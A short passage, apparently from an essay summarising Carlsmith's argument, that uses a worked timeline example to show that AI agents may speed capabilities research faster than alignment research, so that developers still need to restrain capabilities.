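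Agents may also shorten the time available for alignment research. Research on AI capabilities has clearer measures of success than alignment research does, so agents may speed it up more. Suppose people need four years to solve a fuzzy problem, and a system that requires the solution is six years away. If agents free enough people to cut the four years to two, but also make capabilities research four times faster, the system arrives in eighteen months, six months before the solution. Carlsmith therefore thinks that automating alignment research does not remove the need for developers to hold back on capabilities.
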